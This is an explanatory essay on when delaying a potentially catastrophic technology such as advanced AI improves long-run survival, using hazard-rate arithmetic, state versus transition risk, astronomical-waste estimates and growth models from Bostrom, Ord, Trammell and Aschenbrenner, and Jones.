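# Waiting or acting under a risk of catastrophe: when delaying a dangerous technology improves the long-run future

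## What is being compared when one asks whether to wait?

Some technologies could destroy civilisation when first used but, if that first use goes well, could also end dangers civilisation already faces. Philosophers and economists have asked when concern for the long-run future is a reason to postpone such a technology. The recent literature is mostly about advanced AI. A system far more capable than any human might kill everyone, but it might also help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases. The problem isn't limited to AI, though, and a simplified case shows it most clearly.

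Suppose a government has a machine of this kind ready. Launching it today would carry a 10% chance of ending civilisation immediately. If the launch works, it permanently removes the threat of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and every other disaster on that scale. The government's engineers think ten more years of work would cut the chance of disaster at launch to 5%. During those years the old threats would remain, and together they carry a 0.2% chance per year of ending civilisation. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) Should the government launch now or wait?

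Here, "ending civilisation" means causing an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This is close to the wording in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper on whether faster technological progress endangers long-run survival. In an interview with Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples without extinction: a collapse that leaves people as foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and never loses power. A war that killed billions would not count if the survivors rebuilt. Some authors use a broader definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, quoted in the book chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Two people who agree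 about a danger can therefore give different probabilities for it because they define existential catastrophe differently.

The government may be choosing between two risky options, because waiting can be dangerous too. Bostrom (2026) argues this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to launch AI that far surpasses humans. Other writers had likened developing such AI to Russian roulette, but a roulette player can put the gun down and go home. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whose risk of dying on any one day without the operation is small but keeps adding up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revision of their paper, have a similar complaint about a growing economics literature, which studies the trade-off in models that treat standing still as perfectly safe even though it carries a risk if any risky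 technology already exists.

Technologies seldom arrive all at once, and Bostrom concedes that AI may come through a series of gradual advances and deployments with no moment of launch. He still assumes a single launch date because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he thinks the main points carry over.

### From a yearly hazard to a chance of survival

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, δ, which is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. With a constant hazard rate of 0.2% a year, civilisation faces a 0.2% chance of catastrophe in the first year and, if it survives that long, the same chance in the hundredth. Seen from today, the chance that catastrophe occurs in the hundredth year is lower, about 0.16%, because it may have happened earlier.

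Write S(t) for the chance of getting as far as time t without a catastrophe. In each short stretch of time dt, a share δ dt of the remaining chance drops away, so dS/dt = −δS. Starting from S(0) = 1, this gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

The integral is the hazard rate added up over time. At 0.2% a year for 100 years it comes to 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, and e to the power of −0.2 is 0.819, so civilisation has an 81.9% chance of getting through the century. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 18.1%. Simply adding the yearly risks gives 20%, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if civilisation has survived until then. The error is small over a century, but over a thousand years adding the risks gives an impossible probability of 200%, while the formula gives a 13.5% chance of survival.

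Extending the sum over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X. The survival probability, which is the chance that no existential catastrophe ever happens, is e^(−X). X can take any value from zero up, so it isn't itself a probability. An X of 1 gives a survival probability of about 37%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer from this that long-run survival is possible only if X is finite. A constant hazard rate, however small, adds up to infinity if it continues forever. A hazard rate that starts at 0.2% a year and halves every fifty years never reaches zero either, but it adds up to only about 0.144, which leaves an 86.6% chance that catastrophe never comes. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that the world is on a path like this, with risk that is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period.

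### State risk and transition risk

The yearly 0.2% is a state risk, which accrues for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Living with nuclear arsenals is an example, since twenty years of it are riskier than ten. The machine's 10% is a transition risk, which comes with the step of introducing a technology, whatever the date. Switching on an AI system whose effects nobody can predict is an example. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls the two kinds "state" and "step" risks. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) calls step risk "transition risk". *State vs. step risk* also points to a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead, so the idea is slightly older than either book.

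In the government's choice, the transition risk is the launch risk, p(t), the chance of catastrophe if it launches at time t. The state risk is the background risk, the hazard rate the government faces while it waits. Since this is the only hazard during the wait, δ can stand for both the state risk and the background risk.

State risk and transition risk can be shown on a single survival curve. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, plots humanity's chance of survival against time. On a logarithmic scale, a constant state risk gives a straight line sloping down, and a transition risk gives a sudden vertical drop. A launch with a 10% risk multiplies the chance of survival by 0.9. This adds about 0.105 to cumulative risk, the same as about 53 years of background risk at 0.2% a year. The waiting time equivalent to a given launch risk therefore depends entirely on the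 annual background risk.

There is always some reason to end a state risk early. With a transition risk, according to the Forum's entry, there is no presumption for or against postponing. Sandberg adds that the survival curve ends up in the same place whatever the date, as long as the hazard rate afterwards doesn't depend on the transition and the drop is equally large whenever it comes. The machine meets neither condition. A successful launch lowers the hazard rate afterwards, which favours going early, and the drop shrinks as the engineers work, which favours going late. Sandberg's rule for such a case is that people should want the transition earlier if going earlier doesn't make it worse, and most of the disagreement is about whether it would.

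The line between state and transition risks isn't always clear. An experiment at the frontier of virology might release a new pathogen, which is a transition risk, and also spread knowledge of how to make one, which is a state risk. Human activity can create state risks too, since the risk from nuclear arsenals grows with time. The Forum's entry therefore seems too quick to associate state risks with nature (asteroids, for instance) and transition risks with human activity, and to infer that most existential risk lies in transitions because humans cause most of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 per year, more than a thousand times smaller than the 0.2% in the example. If the background risk is anywhere near 0.2%, humans cause almost all of it.

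### Four options

"Should we wait?" can be a question about any of four policies. The comparison below uses the numbers from the example and assumes that a successful launch removes all later risk and that nothing else changes the background risk.

| Option | Launch date | Launch risk at that date | Chance that catastrophe never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | today | 10% | 90.0% |
| Delay, then launch | year 10 | 5% | 93.1% |
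| Never launch | none | none | 0% |
| Slow everything to half speed | year 20 | 5% | 91.3% |

The figure for the delay is the chance of surviving the wait (e^−0.02, or 98.0%) multiplied by the 95% chance of a good launch. Delay is better here because ten years of work halve the launch risk, from 10% to 5%. If they reduced it only to 9%, the figure for the delay would be 89.2%, and the government would do better to launch today.

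Never launching scores zero because a constant background risk goes on for ever. That zero depends heavily on the assumption that only the machine can reduce the background risk. People without the machine would still develop vaccines and might find better ways to keep a nuclear peace. If their efforts halved the hazard rate every fifty years, as in the earlier calculation, never launching would score 86.6%, not far behind launching at once. Bostrom, however, thinks the risk without superintelligence will probably grow as other powerful technologies appear.

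In debates, "never" and "delay" are hard to tell apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call for a global ban on advanced AI. Their proposed treaty has no end date, which sounds like "never", but Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what is presumably a very long delay. The difference matters because an argument against one may not apply to the other. If the background risk is constant, even a launch with a 99% chance of disaster is better than never launching, since a 1% chance of success is better than none. This does not justify launching such a machine today when a safer one could be ready next year.

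A delay holds back one technology while work on its safety continues, whereas a general slowdown holds back the safety work too. In the table, a general slowdown means that the engineers need twenty years to do what they would have done in ten, and civilisation faces ten more years of background risk for no gain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish these policies. Much of their analysis concerns faster or slower movement along one fixed path of technology, but they say that choosing which technologies to support and which to discourage may work better. For example, supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well lower the risk from pandemics more than changing the speed of all research. The extreme case of a general slowdown is stagnation, in which civilisation stays at one level of technology permanently. In their model, the hazard rate then stays constant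 at a level above zero, so the chance of long-run survival is zero.

### Three ways to be "safer"

The word "safer" is also ambiguous. It might refer to the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, to its expected date, or to the expected value of the future, and which option is safer can depend on which of these is meant.

If the government never launches, and the risk is again a constant 0.2% a year, catastrophe is certain eventually, but on average it is 500 years away (one divided by 0.002). If the government launches now, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and any catastrophe happens today. So launching makes catastrophe much less likely but, in the cases where it happens, much earlier. A policy can therefore "bring forward" a disaster without making it more likely, although a newspaper reader who sees that phrase will probably assume otherwise.

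Expected dates can mislead in other ways too. Sandberg notes that the life expectancy of the species is the area under its survival curve, and that with a constant hazard rate the expected time left is the same however long the species has already lasted. If it is 500 years at the start, it is still 500 years after the species has survived for 400. If there is any chance of surviving for ever, the area under the curve is infinite, so an average date of catastrophe makes sense only among the cases in which catastrophe happens.

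The expected value of the future is the broadest of the three measures. If v(t) is the value of a year of civilisation at time t, the expected value is the integral of S(t)v(t) over all future time, so it depends on both the survival curve and how good the years are. Two policies with the same chance of long-run survival can differ in expected value if one reaches the good years sooner, so a delay can lower expected value even when it adds no risk. Expected value also depends on whose lives v includes. An impersonal view counts everyone who might ever exist, and since most of those people would live far in the future, the chance of long-run survival tends to dominate the integral. A person-affecting view, in the sense used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist, and can favour a launch that the impersonal view would postpone. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses the person-affecting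 view throughout, so its conclusions don't transfer directly to the question of long-run survival.

Even the time horizon can reverse the ranking. For about the first 53 years, a civilisation that leaves the machine switched off is more likely to be alive than one that launched it on day one. After that it is less likely to be, and by year 1,000 its chance of survival is 13.5%, compared with 90% for the civilisation that launched the machine. In slides for a conference talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) remark that it is concern for the short term that can motivate slowing technology down. In this example, at least, someone who cares only about the next fifty years has good reason to leave the machine off.

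## How much long-run value does a delay cost?

The table compared the four options only by whether a catastrophe ever happens. A delay also postpones the benefits of a successful launch, and this loss might seem enormous because so many people could live in the long-run future.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The stars are already burning, and their energy goes to waste until someone settles the space around them. The estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which the paper takes to contain about 10^13 stars. If an average star could support ten billion biological people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once. With lifetimes of about a century, each second of delay would then prevent more than ten trillion potential lives.

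Bostrom's second, less cautious estimate allows for people who exist as computer simulations. A star's energy might power 10^42 computing operations per second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38. The loss is then about 10^38 lives per century of delay, or roughly 10^29 per second. Nobody has built anything like the technology this requires, but Bostrom's argument depends only on the numbers being huge.

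Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years and realistic delays last for years or decades, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all of it. He concluded that cutting the risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He made an exception for the person-affecting view, since people alive today may die before the benefits arrive.

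The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed meaning. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, it now usually refers to the cost of never settling space, the loss Bostrom thought more important. His ranking also appears in arguments about AI. A critic's essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, identifies his paper as the intellectual foundation for treating AI's risk to human existence as more important than the risks in ordinary policy.

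### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's figure of over 10 million years is easy to check. Suppose that each year of a settled future is worth the same amount, v, and that the future ends T years from now whatever anyone does. Its total value is vT. Starting t years late loses vt, a share t/T of the total. A delay that loses 1% of the value therefore lasts T/100 years. That is 10 million years for a future of one billion years, and more for a future of several billion.

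If anything, the figure is too low. A delay loses value only if humanity survives, so with a survival probability P the expected loss is P × t/T. An extra percentage point of survival probability is worth 1% of the future's value whatever P is, so at a survival probability of 50% it would make up for 20 million years of delay.

How long the future would last is much less certain than the arithmetic. Ord's book chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* sets out a mathematical framework for such comparisons. In it, he mentions that a typical species lasts about a million years and that the Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion. The table shows how much depends on the length of the future when the survival probability is close to 100%.

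| Length of the future | Share lost to a ten-year delay | Delay that costs as much as one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1% | 10 years |
| 1 million years | 0.001% | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 0.000001% | 10 million years |

If a danger that no technology could remove had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity's future each year, that future would last a thousand years on average. Bostrom's ranking holds only if the future is long, though not necessarily on a cosmic scale. In the government's case, ten years of work raised the chance of long-run survival from 90.0% to 93.1%. If humanity's future had a fixed end date, launching today would be better only if that date were less than about 300 years away. Even this calculation is biased towards an early launch, because it gives the ten years of waiting no value.

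### The galaxies that slip out of reach

Delay also shrinks the region of space we can ever reach. The gaps between groups of galaxies are widening at an increasing rate, so even light sent today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion. About 20 billion galaxies lie within this limit.

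The radius of this region shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach*, a popular account, gives a loss of only one major galaxy a year, or about 160 billion stars. The two figures are compatible, since three average galaxies contain about 150 billion stars at the low end of Ord's range for the number of reachable stars.

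Losing thousands of stars every second is a huge loss in absolute terms, but a tiny share of what humanity could reach. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, waiting 100 million years about 2%, and waiting a billion years about 20%. He sees no reason to rush. A year's delay makes up for the loss if it improves humanity's chance of surviving until it sets out for other galaxies by one part in 5 billion, or if it improves what people eventually do in each galaxy by the same proportion.

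Delay loses space as well as time, because galaxies recede out of reach. With a billion-year future, the lost time is the larger part, at one part in a billion per year. If civilisation could last for trillions of years, the lost time would hardly matter, and the receding galaxies would account for almost all of the loss. Because of them, a gain of one percentage point in survival probability justifies at most roughly 50 million years of delay, however long the stars burn (again for a survival probability close to 100%).

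These figures depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that the model isn't settled science and that some evidence casts doubt on it. The proportions are much the same whether spacecraft travel at 2% or 100% of the speed of light. These losses don't apply to a civilisation that never leaves the Milky Way.

### When the end comes sooner too

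The discussion so far has assumed that a delay doesn't change the date at which the future ends. Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, asks what happens if that date moves. He starts with an acceleration instead of a delay, and imagines that every kind of progress (scientific, economic, moral and so on) jumps ahead by one year. People in 2050 would then live as they would otherwise have lived in 2051. Since life has generally been getting better, this looks like an improvement in every year from now on.

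Ord's chapter contains the proof. Let v(t) be the value of a year of civilisation t years from now, and let T be the date when humanity ends. Without the jump, the value of the future is

V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt.

After the jump, the value at time t is v(t + 1). If humanity still ends at T, the new total is

∫₀ᵀ v(t + 1) dt = ∫₁ᵀ⁺¹ v(t) dt.

The jump removes the first year of the original future, which is worth about v(0). It also adds a year at the end, which is worth about v(T), the value that year would have had if humanity had still been around. The net gain is therefore about v(T) − v(0).

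If the jump also brings the end forward by a year, the new future runs only to T − 1, and its value is

∫₀ᵀ⁻¹ v(t + 1) dt = ∫₁ᵀ v(t) dt.

The first year is missing again, but this time nothing replaces it, so the jump loses about v(0). Both results are approximate because v changes a little within a year. Ord calculates that if v changes by less than 5% a year, the estimates for the missing year and the extra year are each within 5% of the true value.

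To illustrate this result, suppose humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. If humanity jumps a year ahead and the end date stays fixed, it loses the year worth 1 and gains a year worth 6, so the total rises to 20. If the end instead comes a year sooner, the remaining years are worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total falls to 14, even though each of those four years is better than it would have been. Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

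Which case applies depends on what eventually ends humanity. The death of the sun or an asteroid impact would happen at the same time regardless of progress, but a war fought with weapons that progress makes possible would probably come sooner if progress came sooner. Ord doesn't say which is more likely. He thinks economists have overlooked the problem because their models often assume progress continues for ever, so there is always another year to bring forward.

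This is also the way to count the cost of bringing forward a catastrophe that was going to happen anyway. The loss consists of the years removed before it. If the rest of history moves forward with it, the net loss is v(0) for each year, as in the second case. If only the catastrophe moves, people lose the last years before the original date, at roughly v(T) each. In the five-year example, the years would then be worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10 and a loss of 5. For a catastrophe a few decades away, either loss is an immense one by ordinary standards, since a single year contains eight billion person-years of life. It is still minute compared with a billion-year future, which in this case was never available. (Whether an earlier date also changes the probability of catastrophe is a separate matter.)

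Postponing everything by a year loses v(T) − v(0) if the end date T is fixed, and gains v(0) if the end moves back too. Bostrom's calculation assumes a fixed end date. If value soon rises to a high level and stays there, v(0) is negligible and the total value is close to v(T) × T, so a delay of t years loses about t/T of the total.

Nobody knows which case is right, but we can average over them. If q is the probability that the end date is fixed, a jump of one year gains q × v(T) − v(0) on average. In Ord's example, final years are ten times as good as present ones, so a 10% chance of a fixed end date is enough for the jump to break even. The required chance could be far lower if the number of people counts as well as their quality of life, because Bostrom's cautious estimate would put over ten trillion times as many people in the supercluster as there are on Earth today. But this argument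 requires some chance of a future that is both that large and limited by a fixed end date.

A general acceleration could well be good on average, but this doesn't make it important compared with safety. Ord points out that the value of preventing extinction grows with the length of the future, while the value of an acceleration doesn't, because it adds or removes one year however many others there are. For a species with a million years ahead of it, advancing by one year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since advancing all of progress by a year might take something like a year's work from everyone alive.

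### Where the result could fail

These calculations give a happy year in the distant future the same weight as one today. Economists usually discount later benefits by a fixed percentage a year, and even a low rate greatly reduces the delay that a given cut in risk can justify. At 1% a year, a benefit that starts a year late loses about 1% of its present value, so cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay. For it to justify 10 million years, the rate would have to be no more than about a billionth per year. In the government's case, any rate above about 0.34% would favour launching today, if the years of waiting count for little next to those after a successful launch. Bostrom writes that his conclusion can survive some discounting, but he is referring to his claim that delay wastes an enormous amount of value, so the remark doesn't support ranking safety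 over speed.

Ord argues for a discount rate of zero on future well-being. Money is worth less later because people could have invested it and because its future recipients will probably be richer, but neither reason applies to well-being. The chance that humanity won't survive to benefit is a better reason to give later years less weight, though it belongs in the survival curve, where policy can change it. The remaining reason is impatience, and Ord cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefit goes to someone else, such as a future generation. This seems right on the impersonal view, since a person's date of birth is no reason to count that person for less. The 10-million-year figure does not apply if well-being is discounted.

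The t/T formula also assumes that a late start leads to the same future as an early one. This may be its weakest assumption, and a delay could make the future either better or worse. Suppose the values that guide humanity become permanently fixed around the time of the launch. If ten more years of moral and political progress made every later year 1% better, the gain would be 1% of the whole future, about as much as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. If those ten years instead gave a bad regime time to entrench itself, the loss could be just as large. Ord adds that an improvement people would have made later anyway brings only a temporary gain.

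Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* traces to Bostrom the view that people who put the long-run future first should work only on existential risk. That view doesn't follow from the small loss of value caused by delay. A few years matter very little if the rest of the future stays the same, but a permanent change in quality affects all of the future that follows.

Other departures from the formula reduce the value lost to delay. A civilisation might gather resources and use them much later, when it could get more out of the same energy, a possibility Ord mentions in a footnote. It would still lose the fuel that burned away and the galaxies that receded during the delay, but the lost time itself would matter little. The loss would also be smaller if value rose more slowly than the size of the future, because the last few galaxies would add little to what humanity already had.

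## Does bringing an unavoidable catastrophe forward raise the total risk?

Suppose civilisation is going to run two dangerous experiments, each with a 10% chance of ending it, and faces no other threats. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, whether both take place this year or the second waits until 2500. Running the second experiment early may bring a disaster forward, in which case civilisation loses the years in between, but it doesn't make the disaster more likely.

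Other dangers last for as long as civilisation stays at a certain level of technology. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2% a year until civilisation advances past that level, after which it is safe. If advancing takes 100 years, the chance of survival is 81.9%, as calculated earlier. If it takes 50, the chance is 90.5%, because civilisation spends half as long in danger.

Speed makes no difference in the first example and helps in the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show more generally that if the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, faster development can make the next few decades more dangerous but can't make an existential catastrophe more likely in the long run. They credit Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's 2024 paper with noting the point informally.

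### Adding up risk by technology level

Let A be the overall level of technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner interpret broadly. One level might include both the ability to engineer pathogens and the vaccines that protect against them, and δ(A) is the hazard rate that results from the whole mixture. They assume that this rate depends only on A and is always above zero. They also assume that technology keeps advancing without limit, so civilisation passes through each level exactly once.

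The obvious way to find cumulative risk is to go through the calendar and add up each year's hazard rate. We get the same total by going through the levels of technology in order and multiplying the hazard rate at each level by the time civilisation spends there. If technology advances at speed dA/dt, a small step dA takes a time of dA divided by dA/dt. So

X = ∫ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

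where the first integral covers all future time and the second covers all levels of technology from today's upwards.

This change of variables is useful because an acceleration changes only the time spent at each level, not the levels or their hazard rates. If we divide the dangerous zone above into ten equal steps, each step takes ten years at the slower speed and adds 0.002 × 10 = 0.02 to cumulative risk, for a total of 0.2. At double the speed, each step takes five years and adds 0.01, for a total of 0.1.

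The result is harder to believe when the hazard rate is about to rise. For example, suppose three stages of technology normally last fifty years each, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.05% a year, after which the danger is negligible. If civilisation is at the start of the first stage, a sudden leap to the second would immediately quadruple the hazard rate.

| Years from now | Chance of surviving that long without the leap | With the leap |
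|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 100 | 77.9% | 79.9% |
| 150 or more | 76.0% | 79.9% |

For about 93 years, a civilisation that made the leap is less likely to have survived than one that didn't. After that it is more likely to have survived, because it skipped the first stage and would have had to go through the second either way. In slides for a talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that such cases may create an "illusion of risky growth".

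The whole gain comes from skipping fifty years of risk at 0.1% a year. The dangerous second stage still lasts just as long, so a leap is worth little if the present is fairly safe, however dangerous the next stage is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example from a simulation in which the hazard rate is 0.1% today and rises by 2% a year before eventually falling. A ten-year leap cuts cumulative risk by about 0.011, which raises the survival probability from roughly 65% to 65.7%.

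Moving faster helps only if civilisation also stays ahead of its original schedule. Suppose it leaps to the second stage but stays there until year 100, when it would have left anyway. It then spends a hundred years instead of fifty at an annual risk of 0.4%, and its chance of long-run survival falls from 76.0% to 65.4%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore treat a temporary rise in the level of technology, followed by a return to the old path, as a separate case that can raise or lower the total risk. A research race that ends in a long pause at the most dangerous point would be one way to raise it.

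### If catastrophe is certain, and if it isn't

A temporary acceleration shortens the time spent at some levels of technology, which reduces cumulative risk by a finite amount. If cumulative risk is infinite, it remains infinite after the reduction, so catastrophe is certain and the chance of survival is zero either way. If cumulative risk is finite, the acceleration lowers it and makes survival more likely. On these assumptions, a temporary acceleration does not lower the chance of survival.

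This seems to give us a reason to speed up even if we don't know which case we are in. *Book Review*, a discussion of an earlier version of the argument, attributes a similar conclusion to Trammell. Someone who thinks growth is more or less inevitable, and that it either always raises risk or always lowers it, might as well speed it up even without knowing which. If growth always raises the hazard rate, catastrophe is coming anyway, and if growth always lowers it, speeding up can only help.

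Nothing in this reasoning shows that safety lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, their simplest model asks people who want to reduce existential risk to accelerate progress on the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. (They go on to give economic reasons why it might.)

There is also no sharp boundary between the two cases. Cutting cumulative risk by 0.011 multiplies the survival probability by 1.011, whatever that probability is. At 65%, this adds 0.7 percentage points, but at 1% it adds only about 0.01. As catastrophe approaches certainty, the benefit of the same cut shrinks to zero. Someone who thinks civilisation is almost certainly doomed should therefore expect a modest acceleration to do little good or harm.

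A permanent acceleration can do more, because it can make an infinite cumulative risk finite. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2% a year today and is inversely proportional to the level of technology, A. If A grows by the same amount each year, reaching twice today's level after fifty years and three times after a hundred, the hazard rate falls so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain, although civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 51,000 years. If each of these multiples is squared, so that A reaches four times today's level after fifty years and nine times after a hundred, the cumulative risk is 0.1 and the probability of survival is 90.5%.

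A fixed increase in speed would not achieve this, because permanently doubling the speed only halves the total, and half of an infinite total is still infinite. In the example, the faster path gets further and further ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is mathematically correct, but a one-off boost to research, or even a permanent 10% increase in its pace, can't turn certain catastrophe into a chance of survival.

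Stagnation, by contrast, makes catastrophe certain even if more progress would have avoided it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but humanity would then have to relive the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century. If each replay of the century carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving fourteen replays would be below 50%.

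2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the paper, takes this as an argument against pausing technology, because it holds that freezing progress guarantees eventual catastrophe. That is true only if the freeze is permanent. In the government's case, a ten-year delay improved the chance of survival.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, raises a different objection. If risk is low now but a very high peak lies ahead, perhaps because of AI, stagnation might be better than speeding towards the peak. Suppose the present hazard rate is 0.01% a year and the peak has a 50% chance of ending civilisation. For almost 7,000 years, a civilisation that stagnates would be more likely to be alive than one that sets out to cross the peak, and it would last 10,000 years on average. But it would have no chance of lasting for ever, while the civilisation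 that sets out to cross would have a 50% chance, so the objection doesn't justify permanent stagnation if the future could be very long.

At this hazard rate, waiting a century lowers the survival probability only from 50% to about 49.5%, which weakens the case for hurrying. If people used that century to raise the chance of getting past the peak from 50% to 51%, their overall chance of survival would be higher than if they hadn't waited.

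### Experiments that are equally dangerous at any date

The two experiments at the start of this section carry transition risk, not state risk. In *Life and Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones studies how growth theory changes when some technologies save lives and others threaten them. He compares research to Russian roulette, in which every pull of the trigger carries a risk and the only way to avoid it is to stop playing.

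Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, an earlier version of the paper, sets out the model. In each period one person decides whether to do research. With probability 1 − π the research succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction g. With a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the researcher. Someone who does no research keeps the existing level of consumption and faces no danger. To a first approximation, research is worthwhile if

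g > [π / (1 − π)] × V,

where V is the value of a period of life divided by what the person consumes in it. Suppose research would raise consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of death. It is then worthwhile as long as V is below 9.9, or in other words as long as a period of life is worth less than about ten times what the person consumes in it.

On many standard assumptions about people's preferences, V rises as people get richer, because more consumption adds less and less to a comfortable life while they would lose more by dying. They therefore eventually become so rich that they stop doing research. If V doesn't rise with wealth, and the gains from research are large enough compared with the danger, they never stop.

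The disasters in Jones's model don't have to end civilisation. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010), a draft with a closely related model, explains that the risk may fall on each person separately, as with asbestos, or on the whole economy at once. If it falls on the whole economy, catastrophe eventually happens with probability one if growth continues for ever, but an economy that stops growing before a catastrophe happens survives for ever.

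The feature that matters for timing is that the risk belongs to the experiment. Imagine a programme of 100 experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation. At one experiment a year, the risk is about 0.1% a year for a century. At ten a year, it is about 1% a year for a decade. The chance of surviving the programme is 0.999 to the power of 100, or 90.5%, in both cases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find the same thing with their change of variables. If doubling the speed of development doubles the hazard rate, civilisation spends half as long at each level with twice the hazard, and speed cancels out of the sum. (If experiments are more dangerous when people run several at once, it doesn't cancel, and haste raises the total.)

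Under Jones's assumption, postponing an experiment doesn't change its risk, but cancelling it removes the risk. In the example with two experiments, cancelling the second raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, while postponing it for a century leaves the chance at 81%. The delay looks like a success during that century, because a civilisation that has run only one experiment has a 90% chance of still existing. If all the experiments eventually take place, halving their pace gives none of the benefit of cancelling them.

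Stopping is perfectly safe in Jones's model only because the economy faces no other danger. If there is also a background risk of 0.2% a year until civilisation has completed both experiments, postponing the second by fifty years lowers the chance of survival from 81% to 73.3%, and never running it lowers the chance to zero. In the December 2025 revision of their paper, as quoted by 2PM, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if there is any state risk, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is above zero. They add in the abstract that this rate may easily be high.

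Whether this argument favours speed depends on the relative size of the two kinds of risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risk of waiting before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI itself. This was a large part of his reason for thinking fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. If he is right, developing AI early avoids very little state risk, and even a small reduction in the step risk would be worth waiting for.

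### Does the date stop mattering?

Bringing an unavoidable catastrophe forward doesn't raise the total risk, but we lose the years that would have come before it. If those years would be good ones, that is a reason to slow down.

The loss can be much larger than a few decades. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy even when catastrophe is certain eventually. A society that stops at a low level of technology might face a hazard rate of 0.01% a year and last 10,000 years on average. If it keeps advancing and ends up with a permanent hazard rate of 1% a year, it will last only about 100 more years on average from then on. The chance of surviving forever is zero on both paths, but very few people would be indifferent between them.

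From the impersonal view, even 10,000 years is little compared with what is at stake if doom is avoidable. Take Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ten-year leap, which raised the survival probability by 0.7 percentage points. If survival means a future of a billion years, that is an expected gain of seven million years. If catastrophe is certain, the leap loses ten years. Someone who doesn't know which is true should still favour the leap if the chance that doom is avoidable is more than about one in 700,000. A decision about the long-run future should therefore turn almost entirely on what would happen if catastrophe is avoidable, even if that seems unlikely. (Like the 10-million-year figure, this result depends on not discounting future well-being.)

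This principle favours speed in the example only because the leap improves the chance of survival. It would favour delay if ten more years of safety research raised the survival probability by 0.7 percentage points where catastrophe is avoidable. Waiting would then be better in that case, and also if catastrophe is certain, because people would get the extra ten years.

If catastrophe is avoidable, the effect of delay depends on why. More advanced technology may make the world safe by itself, in which case reaching it sooner helps. Or survival may depend on people learning to control a dangerous technology before they use it, in which case they may need more time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model includes only the first possibility, because its hazard rate depends on technology alone. Someone who thinks the second is at least as likely can accept their mathematics and still want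 to wait.

A catastrophe that is "unavoidable" in their model may still be preventable. An infinite cumulative risk means that catastrophe is certain on one particular path of technology, even if people temporarily change their speed along it. They might prevent it by changing the path, for example by banning the most dangerous experiments or developing defences before the weapons they protect against.

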